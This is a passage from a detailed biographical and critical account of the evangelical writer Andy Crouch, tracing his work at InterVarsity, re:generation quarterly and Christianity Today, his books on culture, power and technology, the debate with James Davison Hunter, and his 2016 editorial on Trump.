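# Andy Crouch: campus minister, Christianity Today editor and Praxis partner

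## Campus ministry at Harvard, re:generation quarterly and Culture Making

Andy Crouch is an American evangelical writer and editor whose books are about culture, power and technology. Evangelicals are Protestants who stress personal conversion, the authority of the Bible and the duty to spread the faith. Crouch began as a campus minister with InterVarsity Christian Fellowship/USA, which runs evangelical student groups at American colleges. He later became executive editor of Christianity Today, the best-known evangelical magazine in the United States. Since March 2018 he has been partner for theology and culture at Praxis, which mentors Christian founders of businesses and nonprofits and introduces them to investors and donors.

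Most of the dates for his jobs come from Mars Hill Audio's *Andy Crouch*, and Calvin University's biography, *Andy Crouch*, matches them. The years of the column come from his author page, Christianity Today's *Andy Crouch*. The farewell interview, Christianity Today's *Andy Crouch*, covers twelve years, which puts the start of his staff job in about 2005.

| Years | Post | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years, roughly the 1990s | Campus minister, InterVarsity, Harvard University | |
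| 1998–2003 | Editor-in-chief, re:generation quarterly | |
| 2001–2006 | Columnist, Christianity Today | |
| c. 2005–2016 | Editor and producer, Christianity Today; executive editor from 2012 | *Culture Making* (2008), *Playing God* (2013), *Strong and Weak* (2016) |
| 2017 | Senior strategist for communication, John Templeton Foundation | *The Tech-Wise Family* (2017) |
| Since 2018 | Partner for theology and culture, Praxis | *My Tech-Wise Life* (2020, with Amy Crouch), *The Life We're Looking For* (2022) |

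### The question at Harvard

Crouch became a Christian at 13 through the charismatic renewal in the United Methodist Church, a movement that brought practices such as speaking in tongues and prayer for healing into the denomination. He recalled in Christianity Today's *The New Ecumenists* (2001) that his high school in the Boston suburbs had so few believers that he could not be choosy, and he allied himself with Catholics and Orthodox as readily as with Protestants. He studied classics at Cornell University and then took a Master of Divinity, the usual American degree for clergy, at Boston University School of Theology.

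Crouch's mix of theological traditions began with his job at Harvard. The Gospel Coalition's *Andy Crouch and the Culture Makers* describes much of his theology as still Wesleyan and Arminian, meaning roughly that people are free to accept or refuse God's grace. But on work, he calls himself "100 percent Reformed", referring to the branch of Protestantism that goes back to John Calvin.

The InterVarsity group there emphasised personal commitment to the faith, close Christian community and service to the poor. Crouch thought all of this was biblical, but he noticed that a student could do it without an Ivy League degree, and for much less money. (The price of a Harvard education rose from $23,700 to $33,110 while he worked there.) He lacked a biblical reason for these people to be students at all. He had little to tell them about the hours they spent in the laboratory and the library, or about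 rowing and the university choir.

The biographies and WORLD's *Andy Crouch, Red Sox fan and cultural prognosticator* give the length of this job as a decade but omit its years. The price range suggests the 1990s. If so, the ministry overlapped with Crouch's first years at the magazine he edited next.

His reading on the problem included the sociologist Peter Berger, who argued that societies construct the world their members take for granted; Anabaptist thinkers such as John Howard Yoder, heirs of a tradition wary of state power; and Catholic social teaching. Reformed writers helped him most, because he found in them careful theology that matched what the sociologists had described. By his own account, he discovered them only as he began to write *Culture Making*.

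### re:generation quarterly

Crouch edited re:generation quarterly from 1998 to 2003. Its parent body, the Regeneration Forum, described the magazine's intended readers in a statement that the National Catholic Register printed in October 2002 as *The Regeneration Forum, in its Own Words*. They were college-educated Christians starting careers in the academy, the arts, business, the media, politics and the church. The statement also lists the Forum's values, which include Christian unity across traditions and a refusal to retreat into separate "Christian" music and art. Crouch later criticized that kind of retreat at length.

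Besides the magazine, the Forum ran discussion groups, about 20 of them by early 2001, and an annual gathering called the Vine. About 150 people met over Labor Day weekend at Lake Geneva, Wisconsin. Every participant had to serve on at least one panel as speaker, commentator or moderator, and speakers got only five minutes each, so most of the time went to argument. Services ranged from praise choruses to an Episcopal Eucharist. The organisers wanted Catholics and Orthodox to attend as well as Protestants. More Catholics came in 2000, but none of the Orthodox who had come in 1999 returned.

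John Wilson, editor of the review Books & Culture, discussed the magazine's Fall 2000 issue in Christianity Today's *Are You Re:Generated?* (2000). In the issue, a conservative graduate student at the University of Chicago told how he and a socialist classmate had fought the administration's curriculum plans. A Lutheran medievalist explained why his enthusiasm for Catholic things had made him a better Lutheran. The issue also included an interview with the radio producer Ira Glass and a section on parents, with an essay by the son of a man who had come out as gay. Wilson admired nearly all of it, but he objected to an article praising couples who choose not to have children and was amazed that its author treated ordinary childbearing as the thoughtless option. Wilson was sympathetic to the magazine, but it also had admirers outside the church. In 1999 it won the Alternative Press Award for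 spiritual coverage from Utne Reader, a secular digest of the independent press.

Although the Vine drew mostly people in their twenties and thirties, Crouch disliked talk of "Generation X". In a review for the quarterly, he called for an end to books of generational theory, arguing that people of that age were too varied to share a profile. The blog Postkiwi criticized the review for also oversimplifying. The same blog dates the magazine's "demise" to 2003, without giving a cause, and reports that Christianity Today was putting the back issues online.

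The quarterly's tagline was "community transforming culture". Five years after it closed, Crouch published *Culture Making*, in which he told Christians to give up trying to transform culture.

### Culture Making

InterVarsity Press published *Culture Making: Recovering Our Creative Calling* in 2008. In *From Critics to Creators*, Crouch told Doster that two disappointments led him to write the book. Conservative Christians had sought political leverage and ended up serving the aims of other power seekers. Much of their creative energy had also gone into goods that only other Christians bought. His example was Christian pop, whose founders in the "Jesus music" movement wanted to sing about faith in bars and stadiums, until producers found that safe rock for believers sold better.

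Crouch starts by defining culture as what people make of the world, meaning both the things they make and the sense they make of it all. He borrowed the phrase from Ken Myers, as he had already acknowledged in a magazine column, *Interstate Nation* (Crouch, 2002). He emphasizes the things, because he holds that ideas and values do not become part of culture until someone gives them a tangible form. He therefore told Publishers Weekly, in *Cultivating and Creating Culture* (2008), that his subject was omelettes as well as interstates. From the need for tangible form he draws the book's best-known claim, that culture changes only when people make more of it, and not through protest, analysis or withdrawal.

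*Creating Culture*, an extract published by Christianity Today in 2008, describes four responses to culture that Crouch finds insufficient. He thinks each is sometimes right as a gesture, a single act suited to a single object. Christians should *condemn* the sex trade, as Karl Barth and Dietrich Bonhoeffer condemned Nazism. Serious art invites people to *critique* it. Church architects have always *copied* secular ones, and the only sensible thing to do with a pot of tea is to *consume* it. Crouch objects when a gesture hardens into a posture, the stance a person takes toward everything without thinking. People who habitually condemn have nothing to offer after persuading their neighbours to throw something out. Habitual critics wait for the next thing to discuss. Habitual copiers run a few years behind the fashion, and may build a subculture so complete that its members never encounter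 the original. Habitual consumers, whom Crouch considers the most thoughtless, let the culture decide what they may long for.

The two postures he recommends come from the opening chapters of Genesis. To *cultivate* is to look after what is already good, as a gardener does, and to *create* is to add something new. Both belong to the image of God, the biblical teaching that human beings represent God in the world. In Christianity Today's *Teaching People to Flourish* (2009), Crouch reasons that because God is a creator, those who bear God's image will be makers too. God gives them this work before the fall, the first human disobedience, so it is part of their purpose whether or not it helps win converts.

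Crouch's reading of Genesis gives the Harvard students a reason to study. In his view, a chemist or a choir singer is tending an inheritance and learning to add to it, and needs no further religious justification. But this answers only half of the original worry. If an omelette is culture as much as a dissertation is, a student could follow the same calling at a state college or in a restaurant kitchen. Crouch's argument explains why a Christian might study, but it doesn't make the price of studying at Harvard any easier to justify.

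Crouch offers five questions to ask about any particular product, which he calls an artifact. WORLD's *Making culture* lists them in the book's wording. His favourite illustration is the American interstate highway system.

1. *What does it assume about the way the world is?* The highways assume cars, and 48 scattered states in need of connection. They also assume danger. Eisenhower had seen the German autobahns and wanted a way to move military equipment in case of war with the Soviet Union.
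2. *What does it assume about the way the world should be?* People should be mobile, goods should reach distant markets, and a driver should find the same signs and the same curve on the exit ramp in Ohio as in North Dakota.
3. *What does it make possible?* Crouch's answer is crossing the country in under a week. Trains had done that since the nineteenth century, so the novelty was really that a family could do it in its own car, on its own timetable.
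4. *What does it make impossible, or at least very difficult?* Riding a horse from Boston to Philadelphia. Travellers once did so routinely, and the book's page on the subject, reproduced on its companion site in Culture Making's *Where Have All the Livery Stables Gone*, recalls the inns and stables along those 300 miles. Now a sign at the entrance ramp shows a horse with a line through it.
5. *What new culture do people create in response?* Fast food on its present scale, and Cracker Barrel, a chain of imitation country stores that Crouch says exist only at interstate exits.

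The fourth question is the most useful of the five because enthusiasts for a new thing rarely ask it. The questions help a reader see what a product takes for granted and what it displaces, but judging whether the trade was a good one requires a separate standard. Crouch takes his from the Bible's picture of the life God intended for people.

The highway example also shows that results can differ greatly from plans, since Eisenhower's roads carried few armies and many commuters. Crouch generalizes this point in a chapter called "Why We Can't Change the World". Anyone launching a film or a product can list what it needs, such as distribution and promotion, but cannot guarantee its success. Patheos' *Making Sense of “Culture Making”, Part 7* quotes the book as saying that "there are no sufficient conditions for cultural change" at a large enough scale. A family can set its own bedtimes and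 menus, but control declines quickly beyond the household. Even professional investors and Hollywood studios, who have every incentive to predict what will catch on, keep getting it wrong. Crouch therefore argues that people with cultural power should use it alongside people who have little, and leave the large outcomes to God.

Gideon Strauss, who summarised that chapter closely in Christianity Today's *Making It New* (2008), admitted that he had used "changing the world" as shorthand himself, and ordered ninety copies of the book in advance. David Neff also praised the book in Christianity Today's *Crouch and Culture* (2008). He was delighted that Crouch wrote some 200 pages before mentioning H. Richard Niebuhr, whose *Christ and Culture* had given Protestants the five types into which they had sorted their attitudes to culture since 1951. This early praise came from people and publications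 connected to Crouch. He worked for Christianity Today's publisher and sat on the board of Books & Culture, where Strauss's review appeared. Strauss edited the journal Comment, which made the book its favourite of the year, according to Comment's *Q&A with Andy Crouch, author of Culture Making*. The reviewer in Patheos' *Andy Crouch’s Favorite Letter* found the book accessible but wanted footnotes and a more sustained argument with other thinkers. The book still found an audience, and the readers it influenced included the two future founders of Praxis.

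### The dispute with James Davison Hunter

The most serious challenge to *Culture Making* came from James Davison Hunter, a sociologist at the University of Virginia, who gave it four pages in *To Change the World*, his 2010 book of three linked essays. Hunter contends that Christians who hope to change a culture by changing many individual hearts and minds have misunderstood what a culture is. In an interview with Christianity Today, he compared both ideas and artifacts to the tip of an iceberg, with powerful institutions as the mass under the water. He distinguishes central institutions from peripheral ones by status, so the New York Times is at the centre even though USA Today sells more copies. In his view, deep change takes generations and comes when overlapping networks of elites work inside central institutions.

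Hunter points out that some 85 percent of Americans profess Christianity, yet their public life is thoroughly secular, while Jews, at 3 percent of the population, have had great influence on literature, science and medicine. The comparison seriously weakens any theory that cultural influence depends on numbers, but it gives less support to the claim that elites start cultural change. By Hunter's own account, black intellectuals in the churches mobilised the civil rights movement, and the laws changed only after white intellectuals and clergy from the North joined in.

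In three sentences on Crouch, he writes that Crouch's view is individualistic, that it supposes people can will cultural change into being by making and investing in cultural goods, and that it expects change to come democratically, from the bottom up.

Crouch answered Hunter twice. His review essay, *How Not to Change the World* (Crouch, 2010), is mostly admiring and calls Hunter's book "masterful". But Crouch questions Hunter's view of elites, whom he sees as anxious and much less in command than a generation ago. He adds that new things often begin at the edge, citing the drug industry's dependence on start-ups. He also defends the evangelical subculture, which is surprising given what he had written about Christian pop. Hunter had little good to say about small Christian colleges such as Gordon, where, Crouch points out, Hunter himself studied. Crouch argues that a separate identity can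 also protect a faith. He had spent formative years among mainline Protestants who talked of "faithful presence" in society, the phrase Hunter recommends, and had watched it turn into almost complete accommodation. His sharpest complaint is that Hunter overlooks scholars doing similar work, including the sociologist Michael Lindsay, and dismisses most of the people who might have been his allies.

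In his second reply, *Hunter and I Agree on Culture Making*, Crouch (2010) addresses the three sentences. He points to a whole chapter on the communities that sustain cultural change, and to the chapter in which he denies that anyone can will it. He also accuses Hunter of reversing the meaning of a passage by quoting a line about investors placing bets on cultural goods as though it were advice to Christians. Crouch had mentioned the investors to show how regularly they fail.

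Crouch is right on that point, and there is independent evidence for it. Strauss had described the chapter, including its discussion of stock markets and its scepticism about grand plans, two years before the dispute began. Hunter more or less dropped the matter. In *Faithful Presence Is Not Quietism*, Hunter (2010) acknowledged that he had not evaluated 90 percent of the book and said it would be a terrible mistake for readers to dismiss it. He maintained one criticism, that Crouch did not take institutions and power seriously enough. Crouch had already conceded the part about institutions, adding that *Culture Making* would have been better if he had first read Hugh Heclo's *On Thinking Institutionally*.

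Crouch and Hunter partly talk past each other about elites. Crouch's examples concern where new culture begins, while Hunter's theory is mainly about how it spreads. Crouch cites the Cleveland Clinic, which all sides in Washington invoked as a model of good medicine during the health-care debate, as proof that excellence can come from an unfashionable city. But the clinic is a large institution, and it was national politicians who promoted it as a model. Crouch also says that elites search the margins for models to apply more widely, which Hunter could accept without revising his theory. Crouch's argument is stronger on small-scale culture. The head of a parents' association shapes a school in ways the Secretary of Education cannot, and a theory of central institutions explains little of that influence.

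In practice Crouch and Hunter recommend much the same thing. Hunter's title is ironic, and by his third essay he too wants Christians to drop the language of world-changing and serve well wherever they are. The Other Journal's *How Not to Change the World* (2010), a review with the same title as Crouch's, expressed the hope that Hunter would finally displace Niebuhr, and Neff had hoped for something similar from Crouch. Hunter's sociology does offer students a reason to be at Harvard in particular, if status and networks decide which ideas spread. The Harvard ministry had lacked such a reason, though neither man put it this way. It is an awkward one for a campus minister to preach, because it means valuing Harvard for its exclusiveness.

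Crouch later wrote essays about institutions, and he returned to the criticism in the afterword to the 2023 expanded edition, a conversation with the writer Tish Harrison Warren. In InterVarsity Press' *A Conversation Between Tish Harrison Warren & Andy Crouch on Culture Making*, he names the iPhone as the artifact that has done the most to make culture since 2008. He had left it out of the book because the manuscript was nearly complete when the first iPhones appeared. He now thinks the phone vindicates his emphasis on material things but also exposes the weakness Hunter saw. In his example, archaeologists who dig up an iPhone in ten thousand years, knowing nothing of Apple, the internet or electrical grids, will find that it has no effect on them.

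## Editing Christianity Today and writing about power

Crouch had written for Christianity Today for almost nine years when he joined its staff. The earliest article listed on his website, *A Generation of Debtors*, appeared in the magazine on 11 November 1996. His column there, "Always in Parables", ran from 2001 to 2006. In February 2004 he argued in the magazine that a Christian rethinking of power was overdue, and nine years later he published a book that attempted one.

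Crouch joined the staff of Christianity Today in 2005 and directed several projects there. In December 2012, the magazine changed its leadership for the first time in 12 years (Christianity Today, 2012). Mark Galli became editor and Crouch became executive editor, and the company's president called the pair a "dyad". Galli expected to help the staff shape the content, while Crouch was to ask whom the magazine served, how well it served them and how it earned their trust. Crouch also helped lead a redesign. He said in Leadership Journal's *Friday Five Interview* (2013) that a print magazine has to be beautiful and useful enough that people will pay for it when so much else is free.

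The date of his departure is less clear. The bookseller 10ofThose lists him as executive editor from 2012 to 2016. Christianity Today's farewell interview, *My Work as a Father Will Outlast Any Word I'll Ever Write*, took place on his last day in the office, shortly before a book came out in April 2017. He signed an editorial as executive editor on 10 October 2016, so he left within the following six months. A departure around the turn of the year would fit both accounts.

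### This Is Our City

Crouch did much of his work for the company as a producer. A Point of View guest biography credits him with two documentary series, *Round Trip* and *Where Faith and Culture Meet*. He was also executive producer of This Is Our City, which ran from 2011 to 2013.

The project profiled Portland, Richmond, Phoenix, New York, Palo Alto and Detroit in depth. It also took stories from a "7th City", meaning anywhere else in North America. Crouch told Faith & Leadership that American evangelicalism had grown up with the suburbs, and that its churches tended either to ignore cities or to treat them as places in need of charity. He wanted reporters to look past churches' service projects and find Christians working in a city's own institutions. In Richmond they found two, the director of public health and a senior colleague, who had identified the absence of fathers as a cause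 of many of the city's health problems and had recruited churches to help. Crouch said data supported this judgment and faith had also shaped it, but he did not describe the data.

By the end, the team had published more than 200 stories and brought together more than 1,900 people, according to Christianity Today's *The Top 10 This Is Our City Stories* (2014). The subjects included a Pittsburgh nonprofit that offers an alternative to payday loans, a Denver mattress business and a Portland community with a long-term commitment to one neighbourhood. An essay by Peter Chin, a Korean American pastor in Washington, about explaining racial prejudice to his children reached NPR and the Today Show. The launch in Detroit drew 250 people to the city's art museum, and Christianity Today thought they might be the most racially diverse group it had ever gathered. The project's funders included the John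 Templeton Foundation, where Crouch worked next.

These figures cover only what the magazine did, and nobody seems to have measured what changed in the cities. When Leadership Journal asked Crouch whether he was satisfied with the impact, he called the project a highlight of recent years but suspected that it had affected his own team and the magazine most. He had also noticed that very few of the people he met were known nationally, and he wondered whether anyone could have both a national platform and real local influence. That observation supports his side of the argument with Hunter about elite national institutions. But the Richmond story also partly supports Hunter, because the two officials had their influence through a government department.

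### Playing God

Crouch published *Playing God: Redeeming the Gift of Power* in 2013. He defines power as the ability to make something of the world, the phrase he had used for culture in *Culture Making*. In an interview with Religion News Service, he contrasted this with Nietzsche's view, which he reads as saying that power is ultimately the strong compelling the weak. Crouch thinks creating is a deeper kind of power than forcing. He also distinguishes power from authority, which in ordinary usage is power that others accept as legitimate. For example, a young and beautiful person in a media culture has power without having earned authority.

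Crouch argues that the purpose of power is flourishing, by which he means that people and the rest of creation become everything God intended. His main example is a parent with a newborn. The parent's power is close to absolute, and the child would die without it. Crouch concludes that Lord Acton was wrong to say that power tends to corrupt, because sin is what corrupts, and power can create more power in other people. For example, a good teacher or parent makes someone more capable without losing anything.

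Crouch calls the corruptions of power idolatry and injustice. The Pietist Schoolman's *Strategy Becomes Idolatry* quotes him describing an idol as a thing people make that embodies a false claim about the world's ultimate meaning. Idols offer quick and easy control. People who serve them commit injustice by treating power as a fixed quantity, holding on to their share and leaving others unable to use theirs. Sex slavery is an extreme case. The book also discusses abortion and mass incarceration, which Crouch compares to slavery because a society may come to regard all three as necessary evils.

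Crouch worried most about power that its holders fail to notice. *It's Time to Talk About Power* (Crouch, 2013), a cover essay for the magazine, begins with the flesh-coloured microphone that many pastors wear over one ear. Its makers design it to be hard to see, and it lets a preacher address thousands of people as if across a table. Crouch borrows the idea of "power distance" from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch scholar of national cultures. Powerful people try to look powerful where power distance is high, and like everyone else where it is low. The Atlanta pastor Charles Stanley preaches in a suit from behind a wooden desk, while his son Andy, who is at least as influential, wears a polo shirt and stands by a café table. Crouch also tells of a megachurch pastor who said that power was no problem in his church because "we are all servant leaders here", although Crouch had felt the atmosphere change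 when the man walked into a room.

He argues from this that visible power is easier to hold to account. The American military, with its ranks and insignia, integrated racially faster than country clubs, where an outsider cannot tell how to become a member. The contrast is persuasive, but one piece of his evidence is weak. He notes that Colin Powell led the Joint Chiefs of Staff before Clarence Thomas joined the Supreme Court, but leaves out Thurgood Marshall, who joined the court 22 years before Powell's appointment.

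Several critics objected to the breadth of the word "power". McKirland (2013), in *Yes, Let's Talk About Power*, complained that the essay never defined it, and argued that differences of power have no place among Christians, who should influence one another only through character and spiritual gifts. The book does define the word. Crouch's example of the megachurch pastor is a fair reply to the second point, since a church that disowns power may still contain a great deal of it. But his examples only show how churches are, so they don't answer McKirland's claim about how churches should be.

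The blog Experimental Theology (2014) agreed with the book's main claim but found its definition of power so wide that it included playing an instrument, which reduced some of the book's insights to banalities. Charles Scriven (2014) was more favourable in *Playing God, by Andy Crouch*, a review for the Christian Century, but he objected that Crouch mentions the old dispute between Augustinians and Anabaptists and then declines to enter it because others have already written about it. Augustinians allow Christians to use force in some circumstances, while Anabaptists refuse it. Scriven thought a book on the Christian use of power should take a position on violence.

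Crouch had given part of an answer a few months earlier, in Patheos' *Andy Crouch on Anabaptists and Power* (2013). He said his deepest quarrel was with people who think violence is the deepest form of power, and that Christians who believe in resurrection can take creative risks without fearing death. He admired the Anabaptists' witness but called the state's claim to take life an "edge case". It is hardly an edge case for a soldier or a police officer, so Scriven's objection stands. The objection also strengthens the complaint about vagueness. If power includes playing the cello, it is easy to show that power need not corrupt anyone, but Acton had in mind popes and kings, whose power was in large part the power to punish and kill.

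A French reviewer in Patheos' *Book Review* (2014) liked the book but questioned the parent example, doubting that most parents in history had used their power as well as Crouch supposes. He also thought the argument was aimed at Americans, who distrust power by habit. In France, he thought, few people are troubled when the government bans a comedian's shows, so readers there might first need to learn some suspicion of power.

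### The case for institutions

In his exchange with Hunter, Crouch had admitted that *Culture Making* gave too little attention to institutions. A large part of *Playing God* makes up for this, and *Planting Deep Roots* (Crouch, 2013) summarizes the argument. He defines an institution as a pattern of rules, roles, artifacts and arenas that passes from one generation to the next. His example is baseball, which has bats and gloves, fields to play on, and rules that players learn. It also has roles for people who are good at different things, such as pitcher, catcher and right fielder, whereas a backyard game of catch needs only two people who can throw. *Playing God* adds that a pattern becomes a true institution in its third generation, when nobody taking part can remember the world without it.

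Crouch concedes that some institutions exist only to preserve themselves, and that others, such as slavery, must be abolished. But he argues that the alternatives to institutions are worse, because movements that never become institutions tend to fade and Christians who distrust institutions often end up following celebrities. He borrows the political scientist Hugh Heclo's contrast between two baseball players, Cal Ripken, who served the game, and Barry Bonds, who used it as a stage.

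The sociologist Cole Carnesecca replied that many movements ought to be disposable. In *Two Responses to Andy Crouch on Institutions*, Carnesecca (2013) argued that a reform movement succeeds when an existing institution adopts its aims, and that a movement which has to perpetuate itself has become a "gap filler". Carnesecca agrees with Crouch that a change has to become institutional to last, but usefully corrects Crouch's further claim that movements which fail to become institutions never take root. A movement doesn't need to become an institution if an existing one has adopted its aims. One of Carnesecca's examples, monastic reform, supports Crouch. It changed the wider church largely through orders that had rules, roles and buildings, and some of those orders have lasted for many centuries. Carnesecca also worried that Crouch seemed to have Christian institutions mainly in view, when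 schools, employers and the state shape far more of most people's lives. This Is Our City, then in its last year, partly addressed that concern.

### Strong and Weak

Crouch (2016), in *Strong and Weak*, starts by asking what human beings are meant to be and why they are so far from it. He answers with a chart that puts strength and weakness on separate axes, whereas people usually imagine them as the ends of one line, so that gaining one means losing the other. The vertical axis is *authority*, "the capacity for meaningful action", and the horizontal axis is *vulnerability*, "exposure to meaningful risk", where a meaningful risk is one in which a person could lose something of value. The axes form four quadrants, and the aim is to move toward the one that is high in both.

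| Quadrant | Authority | Vulnerability | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | High | High | Jesus, who taught and healed with obvious authority on the way to a death that only he foresaw |
| Suffering | Low | High | An immigrant father whom a shop owner mocks in front of his daughter |
| Withdrawing | Low | Low | A passenger who never leaves the cruise ship |
| Exploiting | High | Low | A politician who promises voters strength and sends the bill to someone else |

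The Gospel Coalition's *Up and to the Right* retells the story of the father, a Chinese immigrant with little English who could not get a photocopier to work in a convenience store. When he asked for help, the owner tore up his papers and told him to leave. His daughter Abby, then seven or eight, had always thought of him as strong. Patheos' *Strong and Weak* describes the cruise ship as pleasant for a few days but hell for a lifetime, because the passengers have every comfort and nothing to do or to lose. Crouch puts video games and pornography in the same quadrant because they simulate action and risk.

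The example of the politician comes from Christianity Today's *When It Comes to the Next President, We Need More Than Strength* (2016), where Crouch applied the chart to that year's primaries. Donald Trump had promised a border wall paid for by Mexico, and Bernie Sanders had promised free tuition at public universities, paid for by Wall Street. Crouch thought both were offering voters benefits without cost by treating another group as a permanent enemy. He preferred Abraham Lincoln, who refused to demonise his opponents in the middle of a war, and John F. Kennedy, who asked Americans to bear a long struggle.

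Crouch had used the chart before the book appeared. In a talk that Leadership Journal posted in September 2014, he called the three bad outcomes poverty, safety, and idolatry and injustice. The later names are better for applying the chart, because withdrawing and exploiting are things a person can stop doing. Praxis, where Crouch now works, has since used the chart with founders.

Getting to the top right involves two detours. One is sacrifice, which means going willingly to the most broken places. The other is what Crouch calls hidden vulnerability, which means carrying risks that followers cannot see and could do nothing about. Influence's *Flourishing = Authority + Vulnerability* explains that leaders who put all their troubles on display may do it to win sympathy and loyalty. The idea of hidden vulnerability is in some tension with Crouch's 2013 essay, in which he warned about power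 that nobody can see. Ryan Johnson, in The Englewood Review of Books, accepted the idea but saw a serious danger in leaders hiding too much. Crouch's safeguard is a small circle of people who know the truth, though everyone else has to trust that the circle exists and does its job. In 2013 he had advised pastors to find "trustees" who did not depend on them and would speak frankly.

Johnson also quotes a stronger claim from Crouch, that when one group becomes less vulnerable, another inevitably becomes more so. Landlords and employers sometimes pass risk down like this, but a vaccine or a smoke alarm reduces risk for everyone. Crouch gives no good reason to treat vulnerability as a fixed quantity when he rejects that view of power.

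The most substantial criticism of the book came from a review in Comment. The reviewer admired the chart as a way of getting hesitant people to act, but noted that Crouch's main examples, such as rescuing slaves and serving disabled people, have clear goals and an obvious difference in power. The chart is less useful when people who all want flourishing disagree about what it requires. Helen Roseveare, a missionary doctor in the Belgian Congo, gave authority away and took enormous risks, as Crouch recommends. She trained local health workers as colonial rule was ending, and after rebel soldiers captured and raped her, she still came back to build a school for medical staff. Her students then turned against her, in a conflict that ended only when she resigned.

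In his defence, Crouch never promises that authority and vulnerability will succeed, and he means the chart to show people where they stand, not to settle their disputes. He could point to institutions as a way to handle disputes, since their rules and roles let people work together without agreeing on everything. But Roseveare had built an institution, and her case suggests that sharing authority also means sharing the right to decide what flourishing is. Crouch says little about what a leader should do when others define it differently.

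Benjamin Vrbicek, a pastor, objected in *Book Review* that some chapters emphasized flourishing now so much that they neglected the life to come.

### Speak Truth to Trump

Crouch's best-known piece of political writing came six months after the column on the primaries, while he was executive editor. On 7 October 2016 the Washington Post published a recording in which Trump, by then the Republican nominee, boasted of grabbing women by the genitals. Crouch drafted his editorial on a plane to New Orleans, and the magazine published it on 10 October.

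Christianity Today's *Speak Truth to Trump* (2016) begins with a commitment to neutrality. The law bars the nonprofit organisation that owns the magazine from taking sides in campaigns, and Crouch adds that information serves readers better than instructions. But he does not treat neutrality as indifference, because Christians confess that "Jesus is Lord", which he says limits the loyalty they can give to any ruler. He considers all governments idolatrous to some degree, because they invite people to put a ruler in God's place, but thinks some are much worse than others, naming the later Roman emperors and the Communist states. He argues that Christians may never go along with idolatry once it becomes open and demands their public allegiance.

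Crouch first accuses Hillary Clinton of pursuing unaccountable power through secrecy, by using a private email server and refusing to release transcripts of her highly paid speeches. Applying the argument of *Strong and Weak*, he says she shielded herself from the vulnerability of being held to account and so created greater dangers for herself and the country. He also calls several of her policies incompatible with reverence for "the lives of the most vulnerable", and her party hostile to traditional Christian faith. He gives her much less space than Trump because, he says, evangelicals were already criticising her freely.

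Judging by the polls, most of them were not doing the same with Trump. Paul's letter to the Colossians lists sins from sexual immorality to greed, which it calls idolatry, and Crouch finds the list an apt summary of Trump's life. He thought Trump had made an idol of himself and his desires, and showed no humility or capacity to learn. Some supporters had compared Trump to King David, an adulterer and murderer whom God nevertheless favoured. Crouch answers that David repented quickly and deeply when a prophet confronted him, and that his sin still brought disaster on his family and nation.

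Crouch last addresses Trump's reluctant supporters, who mostly hoped that he would appoint conservative Supreme Court judges. Crouch grants that important issues were at stake, but holds that strategy becomes idolatry when people betray their deepest values for influence, as ancient Israel did when it relied on Egyptian chariots. Enthusiasm for Trump, he argues, would give non-Christians good reason to doubt that evangelicals believed what they professed. He ends by asking all American Christians to repent, fast and pray, however they intended to vote.

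The Pietist Schoolman, a blog by an evangelical teacher of history, called the editorial "both overdue and timely" and traced its account of idolatry to *Playing God*. The blogger did not expect the editorial to lose Trump many evangelical votes. Daniel Wallace, a New Testament scholar at Dallas Theological Seminary, recommended the editorial on his blog as thought-provoking.

Wallace's readers were less convinced. One asked why Crouch, in discussing the Supreme Court, had mentioned sexuality, marriage and religious freedom but not abortion. The reader argued that Clinton would certainly appoint judges who favoured abortion rights, and that a vote against her was not the same as a vote for Trump. The reader is right that Crouch leaves abortion out of his discussion of the court. He only implies it in the sentence on Clinton's policies, although it was the main reason many evangelicals cared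 about the court. His general argument could still apply, since he is asking what Christians may do for a good cause, but he doesn't address the cause his opponents thought most urgent. He also blurs the difference between reluctant and enthusiastic support. His point about Christian witness concerns enthusiastic support, but his charge about strategy applies to reluctant voters as well.

Another reader, commenting on Wallace's *Evangelicals should speak truth to Trump*, brought up Esther, the Jewish queen of Persia who persuaded a pagan king to spare her people. If it is idolatry to try to manipulate the levers of history, the reader asked, what was she doing? This is a good objection to Crouch's wording, but his chart suggests an answer. Esther fasted and then risked her life by approaching the king without a summons. She used her authority and accepted the danger that came with it, whereas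 a voter who expects a strong man to protect them runs no comparable risk.

Trump won the election the following month. Many people know Christianity Today's opposition to him from a different editorial, which Galli wrote in December 2019, almost three years after Crouch had left. Galli called for the removal of a president whom the House of Representatives had just impeached, whereas Crouch had written about a candidate and had not told readers how to vote. In Christianity Today's *The Flag in the Whirlwind* (2019), the organisation's new president, Timothy Dalrymple, defended Galli's right to speak as editor. He was gentler than Crouch with those who had voted for Trump in 2016, saying that they had faced "an impossible dilemma", and criticised the "wholeheartedness of the embrace" that followed.

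## The Templeton Foundation and the books on technology

Crouch left Christianity Today for the John Templeton Foundation, which funds interdisciplinary research and conversations "that inspire awe and wonder". There is little public record of his year there. His title was senior strategist for communication, according to Calvin University's biography. The articles Crouch lists for 2017 are a piece on institutions, a review of two books about smartphones and social media, and a sketch of life with Apple's planned home speaker.

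His first book on technology came out during the Templeton year, but he had been writing about the subject since at least 2001.

### Three early essays

In *Promises, Promises*, a column for Christianity Today, Crouch (2001) half-jokingly compared his mobile phone to a household idol. It fitted in his hand, he fed it electricity every day, and it promised him power and protection in return. Pagans served a sky god because they wanted some control over the weather, and Crouch thinks people buy phones, air conditioning and missile defences out of the same wish. He argues that the comparison holds even though phones work, because idols also seem to work at first, or nobody would serve them. Later they give less and demand more, as an addiction does, and in the end they demand human lives. His examples include a computer from 1989 that now serves as a doorstop, because newer machines have changed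 what its owner expects, and the car, which was killing 41,000 Americans a year, 9,000 of them children and teenagers.

The car doesn't fit the pattern well, since Americans in 2001 were much less likely to die per mile driven than their parents had been in the 1960s. The computer is a better example because it might still run perfectly well, and only its owner's satisfaction has declined.

Three years later Crouch had a more exact theory to work with, from Albert Borgmann, a Catholic philosopher of technology. He reviewed Borgmann's work at length in *Eating the Supper of the Lamb in a Cool Whip Society* (Christianity Today, 2004). Borgmann defines a device as machinery that supplies a single good on demand and stays as hidden as possible. His main example is heating. With a hearth, someone had to build the fire, feed it and cover it at night, and the family's life went on around it. A furnace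 in the basement supplies the same heat without any skill from the family, few of whom could repair it. Borgmann calls the gain "disburdenment" and the loss "disengagement". He uses the term "focal things", from *focus*, the Latin word for hearth, for whatever gathers people together and requires skill.

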